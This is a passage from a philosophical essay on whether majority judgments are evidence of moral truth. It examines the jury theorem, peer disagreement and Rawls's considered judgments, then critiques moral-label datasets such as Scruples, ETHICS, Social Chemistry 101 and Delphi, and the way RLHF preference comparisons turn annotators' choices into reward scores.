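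Larger groups still do better than smaller ones on this premise (70% against 62%). That is a reasonable case for asking a crowd rather than one person, but it also means that a very large majority may be only slightly stronger evidence than a modest one. For moral questions, nobody knows how often the shared evidence is misleading.

### Disagreeing with people who seem just as good

A person who distrusts the theorem may still feel she should be less sure of herself when most people disagree with her. Sarah McGrath gave roughly this reason in 2008 for arguing that controversial moral beliefs aren't knowledge. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, traces her argument to two assumptions: that I should give the opinions of my epistemic peers (people who are about as likely to be right as I am) roughly as much weight as my own, and that I should regard other people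 as my peers on moral questions.

McGrath supports the assumption about peers by pointing out that we have no independent and uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right. Moral philosophers have studied the arguments for years and still disagree. People considered wise in one tradition disagree with people considered wise in another. So when somebody disagrees with me about a controversial moral question, I have no more reason to think she is mistaken than to think I am. McGrath takes this test from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

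Sherman shows that this apparently modest approach can require someone to become confident of the opposite view, rather than just less sure of their own. He tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans think it is wrong. If they are all his peers, he should become confident that they are right. There is also no reason to count only Americans. Sherman thinks that most people in the world probably oppose same-sex marriage, and another philosopher, Killoren, has suggested that most of our peers throughout history would have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, partly because slaveholders were more likely than slaves to leave a record of their opinions, but it would be strange if the wrongness of slavery depended on how many people accepted it.

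McGrath later accepted some exceptions. Abolitionists, for example, could reasonably think that the profits of the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. But she doubted that anyone could show the same about a current controversy. Sherman tries to show this for same-sex marriage and equality between the sexes, both of which he supports. He thinks a person can claim an advantage over her opponents if most people who have considered the matter agree that it is an advantage, her opponents would probably admit this on reflection, and she can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. The moving sermons he has heard at Unitarian churches fail this test, since his opponents would call them indoctrination. Being willing to consider that one may be wrong passes it, because almost everyone thinks closed-mindedness is a fault in other people. So does guarding against the common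 tendency to prefer the familiar.

Sherman only needs most of the people who have these advantages to agree with him, even if they are a small part of the population and most of his supporters lack the advantages. This is a sensible answer to McGrath, but Sherman's claims about who is open-minded are mostly impressions, and his opponents could use the same test if they had evidence that reformers were the closed-minded ones. If Sherman is right, we should look for agreement among people whose judgment has no obvious defect instead of polling everyone.

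### Which judgments Rawls would count

John Rawls had described such people in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which proposed starting moral theory from the considered judgments of competent judges. A competent judge has at least average intelligence and knows ordinary facts about the world, including the likely consequences of the acts she judges. She reasons with an open mind, knows her own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests sympathetically. The list includes no moral opinions, which avoids the circularity of choosing judges for having the right views.

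A competent judge's opinion counts as a considered judgment only if it meets several conditions. She must face no penalty for her answer and have nothing to gain from it. She must have looked into the facts, given each side a fair hearing, and feel certain of her answer. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and she must respond to it directly instead of applying a moral principle. There must also be evidence that competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used a looser version that excludes judgments people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

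These conditions would exclude most of a crowd's answers. The stricter version would exclude every answer about an invented dilemma, such as whether to sacrifice one stranger to save five. Both versions would exclude answers from villagers who fear gossip and so say they disapprove, and from parents who want to keep their say over their children's marriages. Both would also exclude the ratings in Krupka and Weber's experiments, because those raters earned money by giving the most common answer. Many of the remaining answers would come from people who had spent a few seconds on the question and wouldn't claim to be certain.

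If a pollster applied the last of Rawls's 1951 conditions and kept only the judgments that other competent judges share, those judgments would be bound to agree, so their agreement would give her no new evidence. Rawls didn't have this problem because he wasn't counting how many people agreed. He used considered judgments as data for a moral theory to explain, and later stressed that a good theory might lead us to revise some of them.

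Excluding uninformed answers can also mislead. Suppose the pollster discards the answers of the 50 villagers who disapprove only because of the preacher's false claim about separation. Of the remaining 50, 45 disapprove, a majority of 90%. But if the misinformed villagers learned the truth and changed their minds, only 45 of all 100 would disapprove. Discarding their answers preserves the majority because they had seen nothing wrong with such marriages before the preacher misinformed them. It is therefore better to inform people and ask again than to discard their answers.

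### How consistent people can produce an inconsistent majority

Even if everyone in a group is a good judge, adopting the majority's opinion might be a mistake. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, compares two cases. In one, you remember a car going through a red light, but most other bystanders, who had just as good a view, say the light was green. Pettit thinks you should believe them, and the jury theorem explains why. In the other, you think abortion is gravely wrong, but most people you consider equally intelligent, informed and impartial think it isn't. Most of us feel it would be servile to change your mind just because they outnumber you.

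Pettit explains the difference by how many other beliefs you would have to change. You can accept that the light was green and keep your other beliefs, except perhaps some about your eyesight. But a belief about abortion is connected to many others, such as beliefs about killing and about who has rights, and it will clash with them if you change it alone. You could avoid the clash by adopting the majority's view on all the connected questions, but those views may contradict one another even if each person's views are consistent. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

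Suppose three raters consider a salesman who tells a customer something true but misleading.

| | The act deceives | Deceiving is always wrong | The act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater B | yes | no | no |
| Rater C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater is consistent. B thinks that the salesman deceived the customer but that deception is sometimes fine. C thinks that deception is always wrong but that the salesman didn't deceive anyone. Yet most raters think the act deceives, most think deceiving is always wrong, and most think the act isn't wrong, and these can't all be true. A company that asks only whether the act is wrong will label it "not wrong", while one that asks the other two questions and draws the conclusion itself will label it "wrong". A majority label on the act alone, like some of those used to train Delphi, an AI model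 that judges everyday conduct, doesn't show this conflict.

Adding more raters may not make the majority more likely to be right. Suppose that an act does deceive, that deceiving is always wrong, and that 101 raters are each right about each of these claims with probability 0.6, independently. Each rater calls the act wrong only if she accepts both claims, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she is worse than chance about the conclusion despite being better than chance about each claim. The majority gets both claims right about 96% of the time, but it correctly calls the act wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Whether people are more likely than not to be right can therefore depend on which part of a moral question they answer.

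Pettit considers changing your mind on one question first, then adjusting your other beliefs to fit. The result depends on which question you start with. Suppose you answered no to all three questions about the salesman. If you first change your answer on whether he deceived the customer, you end up agreeing with B, but if you start with whether deceiving is always wrong, you end up agreeing with C. Either way, your beliefs are consistent and you have no reason to change them further, yet only the order of the questions determined which rater you agree with.

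Deferring only to large majorities is safer. A consistent person can accept at most two of the three claims that conflict here, so support for the three can't add up to more than 200%, and they can't all have more than two-thirds support. Somebody who defers only to majorities of at least 70% will therefore never have to accept all three. But the threshold rises with the number of connected claims. It is 90% for ten claims that can't all be true together, and moral beliefs about killing or honesty probably have at least that many connections.

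Pettit's argument is about when to replace your belief with the majority's. He sets aside the possibility of only becoming less certain, so even if he is right, the majority's view may still be some evidence. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong could keep that belief but hold it less firmly after learning that most of her peers disagree.

### When a majority raises the probability

How much less firmly she should hold it depends on why her peers disagree. In general, for any moral claim,

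odds after the poll = odds before the poll × (probability of this result if the claim is true ÷ probability of this result if it is false).

A majority is evidence for a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Björnsson gives an example in which a majority is evidence against its own opinion. Suppose that if responsibility is incompatible with determinism, 75% of people will say so, but that if the two are compatible, the question is so confusing that people will split evenly. A survey finds that 58 out of 100 people say they are incompatible. This is closer to an even split than to 75%, and is about 270 times more likely if the two are compatible. Even someone who began by thinking incompatibility three times as likely as compatibility should therefore end up about 99% sure that the majority is mistaken.

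Majority agreement with a moral claim raises the probability that the claim is correct if three conditions hold. The claim must have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the poll, respondents must sincerely answer whether the claim is correct, and a majority must be less likely to agree with the claim if it is false than if it is true. The last condition usually holds when respondents do better than chance on that particular question, but it isn't enough for them to be good judges in general. How much the probability rises depends mostly on how independently respondents formed their opinions.

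The 65 converts in Ana's village are evidence that marrying without consent is wrong only if the preacher would have been less likely to persuade them had there been nothing wrong with it. If he is eloquent enough to persuade people either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the conversions are no evidence. Suppose instead that he had a 0.8 probability of persuading them if he was right and 0.6 if he was wrong. The ratio is then only 4 to 3, so someone who started out undecided should be about 57% confident that such marriages are wrong, far less than odds of 70 million to 1 would justify.

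The pollster would learn more from visiting other places. Suppose she finds five villages that have had no contact with one another or with the preacher, and the majority in each is right about such questions with probability 0.6. If she starts with even odds that marrying without consent is wrong, and all five majorities disapprove of it, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. But the villages may agree because parents in all of them dislike losing their say. In that case the five majorities reflect one shared interest, and she should ask people who have no children to marry off.

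## What moral-label datasets ask and record

People who train or test AI systems on moral labels usually take the labels from a published dataset, so they inherit its question, its answer options and its rule for combining the answers. A few datasets from 2018 to 2021 matter most because, although they are outdated as technology, newer datasets still contain items and labels copied from them.

### The datasets that others build on

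In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on an online game about a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors saw pictures of two outcomes, such as the death of an old pedestrian or of a young one, and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The game collected about 40 million decisions. The researchers estimated how much each feature of the characters affected people's choices, rather than giving each dilemma a majority label. For example, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The researchers presented the results as a measure of what the public expects of machines. They had asked what the car should do, but their estimates only describe how people chose.

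*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected judgments that people had already given on a Reddit forum. Users there describe a conflict and ask "Am I the a-hole?" Others reply with initials for one of five verdicts: the person asking is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The dataset contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per story. Each story's label is the verdict with the most votes, though the dataset also keeps the full count.

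In one story, the author shut the door on a salesman before the salesman could speak. All seven voters sided with the author, so the story's label put the salesman in the wrong, although the author hadn't asked about him. The forum has a code for "nobody is in the wrong", but a voter who only wanted to reassure the author could easily have used the code for "the other person is in the wrong".

For another part of Scruples, Lourie and colleagues randomly paired 10,000 actions from the stories and had five paid workers pick the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The researchers had first screened the workers with software that rates people as more reliable when they agree with other workers. This removes careless people when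 questions have known answers, but on moral questions it may also remove people with unusual views, which would account for some of the agreement in the dataset.

Lourie and colleagues say that their work belongs to descriptive ethics, and the way they measure success supports this. To find the best score any model could achieve, they imagined an oracle that knows what proportion of the community would choose each verdict but doesn't need to know who was actually in the wrong. They also point out that a model's probability of 0.5 for a verdict could mean either a 50% chance that everybody would choose it or near certainty that half would. They designed a version of their model that distinguishes the two cases.

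Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), in a different order. For the part on commonsense morality, they paid workers to write short scenarios to fit the labels, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. They also took longer stories from the same Reddit forum, but only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. A model that scores well on these items can correctly label cases that nearly everyone found easy.

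Untrained workers also wrote the parts of ETHICS that are supposed to represent moral theories such as utilitarianism. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 moral datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, reproduces some items from ETHICS. The utilitarian part includes the judgment that a clear view from a roof is more pleasant than a cloudy one. In the commonsense part, talking loudly in a crowded cinema is "morally wrong", while bringing a passport to board a plane is "not wrong". Clausen and colleagues reasonably object that such items look more like etiquette, personal preference and general knowledge than morality.

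*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) asked paid workers to write rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and to answer questions about them. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues merged material from Scruples, ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and two other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they used to train Delphi.

| Dataset | Who answered | Question | Answer options | Aggregation | Makers' claim | Sense that fits best |
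|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website | "What should the self-driving car do?" | Two pictured outcomes | Effect of each feature on choices | A measure of public expectations | Sentiment |
| Scruples, stories | Reddit users | "Am I the a-hole?" | Five verdicts on who is in the wrong | Most votes, with full counts kept | Descriptive ethics | Sentiment, perhaps mixed with the forum's norms |
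| Scruples, pairs | Five screened workers per pair | Which action is less ethical? | Either action | Majority, with counts kept | Descriptive ethics | Sentiment |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 paid workers, nearly all long resident in the US | Several questions about each written rule | Mostly five-point scales | None for most rules, which only one worker annotated | Descriptive norms | Social norms, as individual workers perceive them |
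| ETHICS, commonsense part | Paid English-speaking workers and Reddit users | Workers wrote a clearly wrong act and one that wasn't | Wrong or not wrong | Makers kept cases with strong agreement | Shared moral judgments | Unclear between norm and sentiment |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | The people behind five earlier datasets | Whatever each dataset's makers had asked | Free text, yes or no, or a choice of two | Varies with the source | Descriptive ethics | A mixture |

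The last column is an interpretation of each dataset's design, and individual respondents may have treated the task differently. Several of the questions are worded as questions about moral correctness, but the teams' methods for collecting and combining answers don't test whether an answer is correct. To treat any of these labels as moral truths, a user would need a further principle linking people's answers to what is morally correct.

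### One record in Social Chemistry 101

Social Chemistry 101 is the most useful of these datasets for telling the senses apart, because its makers asked about several of them separately. Clausen and colleagues reproduce an item that began as the title of a Reddit post about "asking my so [significant other] to eat like a normal human being." A worker read it and wrote the rule "It's wrong to make fun of your partner's eating habits."

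Under the instructions, workers had to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old who doesn't know how the world works, which meant describing a community's norms. But the rule this worker wrote has the form of a moral judgment, and nothing shows whether she is condemning the mockery herself or using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, as Marta does when she warns her niece about eloping.

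A worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, then broke it into an action ("making fun of your partner's eating habits") and a judgment ("It's wrong"), and answered questions about them.

| Field | Question to the second worker | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | Which point on a scale best matches the rule's original judgment of the action? | An interpretation of another person's sentence |
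| Agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | An estimate of other people's opinions |
| Cultural pressure | How much cultural pressure do you, or those you know, feel about the action? | A report of felt expectations |

Suppose the second worker chooses "bad", "75–90%" and "pressure against". The record then contains the rule writer's evaluation, the second worker's interpretation of it, and the second worker's estimate of how many people share that evaluation. The second worker never gave her own opinion, but a reader who saw only "bad" might mistake the label for it.

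The scale for social judgment mixes evaluations with a claim about a social norm. It runs from "very bad" to "very good", and the descriptions at its ends are evaluations, such as "spiteful" and "generous". The middle value is "Expected / OK", which the instructions explain as "Normal; generally expected by society". The examples are wearing clothes and showing up to work on time, both of which are more or less compulsory. But the middle value also fits the rule "It's OK to turn down an invitation if you're not interested in going", where the act is merely allowed. In one of the sample rules, the holidays are "expected" to be difficult for people who are grieving, which only means that the difficulty is predictable. If a researcher later codes the middle value as zero, that zero could represent an act that people must do, an act that they may do, or a feeling that they will probably have.

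Forbes and colleagues asked workers to interpret the rule instead of judging the act because they wanted to keep controversial opinions in the dataset and mark them as controversial. They write that workers could register disagreement with a rule through their estimate of how many people would agree with it. But a person can disagree with a rule that she thinks nearly everyone accepts. Marta doesn't believe in the rule "It's wrong to marry without your parents' consent" and Josef does, but if they annotated it, their records would be identical. Both would choose "bad", say that most people agree, and report strong pressure against marrying without consent.

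Another weakness of the agreement estimates is that the question doesn't specify which people the worker should have in mind, and nobody compared the answers with a poll. To see how annotators differ, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people with more education tended to give higher estimates of agreement, though the effects were small. If all the workers were estimating the opinions of the same public, some must have been more mistaken than others. They may instead have been thinking of their own friends and neighbours.

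Combining the fields can also hide what they record. In one of their charts, Forbes and colleagues multiply social judgment, scored from −2 to 2, by agreement, scored from 0 to 4. A "bad" act with nearly universal agreement gets −1 × 4 = −4, the same score as a "very bad" act on which people are evenly split (−2 × 2). They acknowledge that this arithmetic isn't statistically proper and use the chart only to illustrate the spread of the data. The chart does show that judgment and pressure can differ. Workers reported strong pressure about some acts that were morally neutral under the rules, and little pressure about some that were good or bad.

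So a careful user could keep the senses apart, up to a point. Simplifying the records makes this much harder. According to Talat, Blix and colleagues, who criticised Delphi in two papers, the Commonsense Norm Bank pairs descriptions of situations with judgments about them. In that format, the rule about mocking a partner's eating habits would become the action and the words "It's wrong". The pair would leave out the estimated agreement, the felt pressure and the fact that the person who wrote the words had been asked to explain how society works.

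### What the critics of Delphi argued

Delphi was available on a public website from October 2021. If a visitor typed "killing a bear", it answered "It's wrong". Adding "to save your child" changed the answer to "It's okay". Jiang and colleagues called it the first unified model of descriptive ethics, and wrote that they were not trying to model moral truths. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) replied within weeks, and *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the criticism to any model of this kind. Their main objections concern the contents of the data, the effect of averaging, and the status of Delphi's answers.

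Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi's makers treated judgments of many kinds as moral. Delphi's answers were "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, and "indefensible" for cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag. Talat and colleagues say that this lumps medical advice, religious rules and political positions together as "descriptive morality". They add that even an ordinary question such as "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require, and only the last of these could be an ethical question.

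Talat and colleagues are clearly right that such judgments occur, though they don't count them. Their examples are answers that Jiang and colleagues had printed, which don't show how much of the training data is of this kind. Their claim that the judgments aren't moral is convincing for the soy milk, which would harm only the drinker, but less so for the coffee. A religious code can be part of a community's morality in the descriptive sense, and telling a Mormon that he shouldn't drink coffee resembles what Raz's Catholic expert tells his Orthodox friend. Delphi's answers look the same in both cases, so a visitor can't tell a medical warning from a report of somebody else's religious rule.

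Delphi's makers could also have avoided some of this, because Social Chemistry 101 has a field in which workers sorted rules into morality, social norms, advice, and descriptions of how things are. The instructions give "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes" as an example of advice. Forbes and colleagues used rules from every category in their own experiments but suggested that later users might filter them. Filtering would have been imperfect, because the categories overlap and workers could choose several, but it would probably have removed a good deal of health advice.

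The charge about averaging starts with an ox. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest in which people guessed an ox's weight, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue as follows:

1. An average of guesses is useful when a question has a single answer that somebody can verify, as the weight of an ox does.
2. Moral questions aren't empirical in this way.
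3. So whoever treats the average moral judgment as the answer is treating the usual view as the right one.

Hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and slavery was once accepted in the United States. A model trained on the judgments of such a population could inherit its prejudices.

Talat and colleagues call using averages for morality a category error. That claim is stronger than their argument requires, and moral realists would reject it. A realist thinks there is a correct answer about how to treat Roma people, and the jury theorem would allow a majority to find it under the right conditions. But a crowd's moral judgment can't be checked afterwards, as its guess at an ox's weight can be checked by weighing the ox. Without an independent check on whether a particular crowd judges well, its average can't simply stand in for the correct answer, and this is enough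 to support their conclusion. The examples also work for anyone who thinks majorities can be morally mistaken, which is nearly everyone except simple relativists.

"Averaging" is a loose description of what Delphi does, since most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have only one annotator. The averaging comes from the training. Talat and colleagues assume, because Jiang and colleagues hadn't yet published the details, that the training minimises a quantity like

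−Σ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ),

where *s*ₙ is the *n*th situation, *j*ₙ is the judgment attached to it, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that judgment. Suppose the data contain 100 records of essentially the same situation, and 60 of them have "It's wrong" while 40 have "It's okay". The sum is then smallest when the model gives "It's wrong" a probability of 0.6, so a well-trained model reproduces the division of opinion. If it then prints only its most probable answer, it will print "It's wrong" every time. The majority takes over at that last step, and the website's visitors never learn about the other 40.

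Jiang and colleagues repeatedly praised their data for containing diverse judgments. Talat and colleagues point out that conflicting judgments belong in a description of what people think, because people disagree, but that someone who wants a single answer about what is right can't accept contradictory ones. They also doubt that the data were very diverse, since the annotators of the source datasets were overwhelmingly white and American. Jiang and colleagues had already noted that the judgments mainly reflect English-speaking cultures in the United States in this century.

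Talat and colleagues also think that a society forms its ethics through continual debate and dissent, so nobody can extract them from public opinion at a given moment. They say a model built from existing judgments appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object, which they call "populism without democracy". This is persuasive as a point about authority, since neither the crowd workers nor the people the model answers voted on how it should respond. It is less persuasive as an account of correctness, because a society can debate a question at length and still reach the wrong answer.

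### "It's wrong" and "Most raters called it wrong"

The most ambitious charge is that Delphi is normative, whatever its makers call it. Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgments are by nature prescriptions about how things ought to be, so Delphi, which was built to output moral judgments, outputs prescriptions.

Suppose two versions of Delphi are trained on the same labels and given a description of Ana's marriage after the preacher has visited, when 95 of the 100 villagers disapprove of it. One prints "It's wrong" and the other prints "Most raters called it wrong". Ana can accept the second sentence and still think she did nothing wrong, but accepting the first would mean condemning her own marriage. The villagers' answers make the second sentence true, but she would need a bridge principle to infer the first from them. Delphi's makers left the raters out of its answers, so a report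 of the raters' opinions reads as a verdict. Talat and colleagues are therefore right that the form of the answer matters.

To be accurate, a descriptive Delphi would have to print "Most people like our raters would probably call this wrong." Visitors typed in situations that nobody had ever rated, and for these "Most raters called it wrong" would be false. A researcher could check this prediction by asking such people, but nobody could check "It's wrong" in the same way.

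The premise that every moral judgment is a prescription is also too strong, since detached statements like those of Raz's expert prescribe nothing. Visitors could in principle read Delphi's answers as detached statements too, and the website warned people not to use the model's outputs as advice. But the expert's friend knows exactly whose law the expert is describing, whereas a visitor to Delphi would have to know about Reddit, five datasets and the American workers who annotated them. The warning is also easily lost when someone copies an answer into a message or builds another program on top of the model.

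Talat and colleagues sometimes conflate two senses of "normative", influencing norms and saying what people should do. They write that a model that generates moral judgments can't avoid "creating and reinforcing norms, i.e., being normative". But a purely descriptive statement can also weaken a norm, as when Bursztyn and his co-authors told Saudi husbands how many other men approved of women working. If influencing norms made a statement normative, publishing an opinion poll would be normative too, and the distinction between normative and descriptive statements would be useless.

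How people use an output matters as much as how it is worded. Suppose a company's email program blocks any message that Delphi classes as wrong. If the company changes the output to "Most raters would call this wrong" but still blocks the same messages, nothing changes for the people who write them. The company has decided that the raters' disapproval is a good enough reason to block a message, and that decision is normative. In contrast, a sociologist who used the original Delphi to predict the results of a survey could read "It's wrong" as shorthand for "the respondents will say it's wrong", without prescribing anything.

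The charge that Delphi's makers treat its answers as moral claims is better supported by their behaviour than by the nature of moral judgment. In their 2021 paper, three of them marked selected answers as approximately correct, including one that said you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. Talat and colleagues point out that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists allows coffee in moderation during pregnancy. If the answers were predictions about crowd workers, checking them would have meant asking crowd workers. Researchers who rely on their own opinions instead are treating the answers as claims about what people should do.

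Jiang and colleagues have since changed how they describe the project. By 2022, as Clausen and colleagues note, they were among those arguing for a hybrid approach, in which moral principles constrain what a model learns from human judgments. *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment*, which they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants. It lists limited cultural awareness and biases among the system's failures, and connects the hybrid approach to Rawls.

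Describing Delphi as a predictor of US participants' judgments answers much of the criticism, because it names a population and makes a testable claim. But the description doesn't fit easily with the worry about bias. If the participants are prejudiced, a perfect predictor of their judgments will reproduce their prejudice without making any prediction errors. Some of Delphi's biases may be worse than its raters', and those would be prediction errors. To object to the rest, Jiang and colleagues need a moral standard that doesn't come from the raters. They also need one to choose the principles in a hybrid system. That is no reason to leave prejudice uncorrected, but a corrected Delphi is partly normative, as the critics said.

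The appeal to Rawls gives the project only limited support. He did let principles correct people's judgments, but his conditions for a considered judgment would exclude most of the judgments that paid workers and Reddit users make.

### What has changed since 2025

Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, 27 belong to a single family whose members borrow items or examples from one another. Most of that family traces back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. Nine datasets come with the name of a moral theory but no definition of it, and another eight have no stated theoretical basis. Clausen and colleagues couldn't tell whether three of the datasets were meant to be normative or descriptive.

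The intended meaning of a label can change when another dataset reuses it. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has a section of moral scenarios adapted from ETHICS. It asks in which of two scenarios, if any, the main character does something clearly morally wrong "according to ordinary moral standards" in the United States as of 2020. The added phrase improves the question by specifying a community's standards at a particular time. But the workers who wrote clearly wrong and not clearly wrong scenarios for ETHICS may have relied on their own views, so they may not have meant their labels as judgments about those standards.

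Translation also changes some items. OpenAI published a version of the exam in other languages in 2024, and Clausen and colleagues compared some of its German and French items. In one scenario, the narrator turns up the radio until it is as loud as the neighbour in the French version, but so that the neighbour can't sleep in the German one. A model may therefore be right to give different verdicts on the two. All of the translations keep the reference to American standards, so German speakers are tested on American norms.

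Newer datasets show some signs of change. By Clausen and colleagues' classification, six of the eleven datasets from 2025 are independent of the old family, compared with 12 of the 34 earlier ones. For one of the six, UniMoral, Kumar and Jurgens recruited annotators for each of several languages and gave them psychological questionnaires, so users can compare a person's judgment with that person's general moral outlook. However, some of its scenarios come from Reddit or from language models, and Clausen and colleagues doubt that these reflect much cultural diversity. In CharMoral, another of the six, language models labeled scenes from film scripts. These labels reflect what the models learned from people's text and don't directly record any person's norm or sentiment.

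Some researchers have stopped looking for a single label. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a benchmark that compares the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers in the World Values Survey, country by country. On an item about whether respondents would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, the tested model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. This result shows where the model stands relative to actual populations without requiring anyone to decide which country has the right attitude. However, the survey mixes different kinds of questions. The item about neighbours is about a personal reaction, while another, about whether abortion is ever justifiable, sounds like a question about moral correctness.

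Clausen and colleagues also recommend changing the vocabulary. Researchers who score a model against ordinary people's labels usually report its "accuracy", as if the labels were moral truths. Clausen and colleagues think it would be more honest to report "agreement", and to call an act "unexpected" instead of "morally wrong" when the data only show what people expect. They think it would be better still to test whether a model gives the same verdict when a scenario is reworded, or whether its verdicts follow from a moral theory it has been told to apply. Neither test relies on human labels as the truth. But a model that condemned interracial marriage in every wording would pass the first test, so consistency can reveal some faults but can't show that a verdict is right.

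There is little data for the second test. In an August 2026 position paper, Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers have plenty of material on what people value but almost none on what moral theories imply. They call applying a theory's principles the "moral norm problem", which is unrelated to social norms in Bicchieri's sense. To solve it, a model has to take a question *q* and a theory *T*, and produce a judgment *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from *T*'s principles. Checking this requires reference data that show which principles each theory contains, how they apply to particular cases, and what counts as applying them correctly. No shared collection of this kind exists, so each new benchmark uses its own version of utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. A model might do well on one version and badly on another without anyone being able to explain the difference.

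Without these data, researchers tend to use surveys instead. Kierans and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark whose makers define moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but score it with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of which concerns, such as harm or loyalty, people find morally important. Treating harm as important doesn't show that a model can reason about it. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about harm and still reach opposite verdicts, because the utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while the Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Kierans and colleagues audited a selection of benchmarks, including several from 2025 and 2026, and found none that met all of their requirements for testing moral reasoning.

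They want experts from several ethical traditions to build the missing reference data. The data would be useful, but they would record what each theory implies about a case, which is narrower than moral correctness. Suppose Ana's marriage harmed nobody. An expert can certify that she did nothing wrong according to a theory that lets adults do as they like if they harm nobody. A second expert can certify that she did wrong according to a theory that gives parents a right to be consulted. Both labels could be accurate, and the two villagers who disagreed about her marriage at the start could accept both and still disagree.

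## What preference comparisons in language-model training record

The labels in datasets such as ETHICS are verdicts on what people do. Companies that train chatbots also pay annotators to judge what chatbots say. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads a request and two answers to it, then chooses the better answer. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to marry without her parents' consent, and one answer reassures her while the other scolds her. An annotator who picks the reassuring answer may think Ana did nothing wrong, may only find scolding rude, or may be following an instruction to favor supportive answers.

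Questions like Ana's are rare in this kind of data. OpenAI's researchers sorted the prompts used to train InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, and found that only about 1% of the prompts used for comparisons asked for a moral judgment. But annotators had to watch for biased, toxic or otherwise harmful answers whatever the prompt was about, so their moral views, or their guesses about the company's, could affect almost any choice.

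### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a measure learned from human choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given, into InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
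2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of answers, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts the contractors' choices.
4. They trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had at the end of step 1.

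The formula that links scores to choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is one half. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a high score can't show that an answer is good. It only shows that annotators would choose it over answers with lower scores, and both answers in a pair might be terrible.

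Turning the formula round gives the difference that fits a given split:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

If 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B, the difference between the two answers' reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Those annotators might have known the date of a battle that B gets wrong. If both answers are accurate, they might have liked A's chatty tone. Or they might have remembered a company rule that answers about medicines must mention a doctor, which only A does. The reward model learns the same difference in each case because it learns only from the choices.

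The company should respond differently in each case. If 100 annotators judge the date independently and each is right 60% of the time, the jury theorem's formula gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, that a 60 to 40 majority is right. The chatbot should then give A's date almost every time. If the annotators differ in taste, the company might let users choose a tone. If they forgot a rule, the company should remind them of it, since it already knows which answer complies. Collecting more choices wouldn't help the company tell these cases apart, because the difference stays at 0.41 whether 100 or 10,000 people split 60 to 40.

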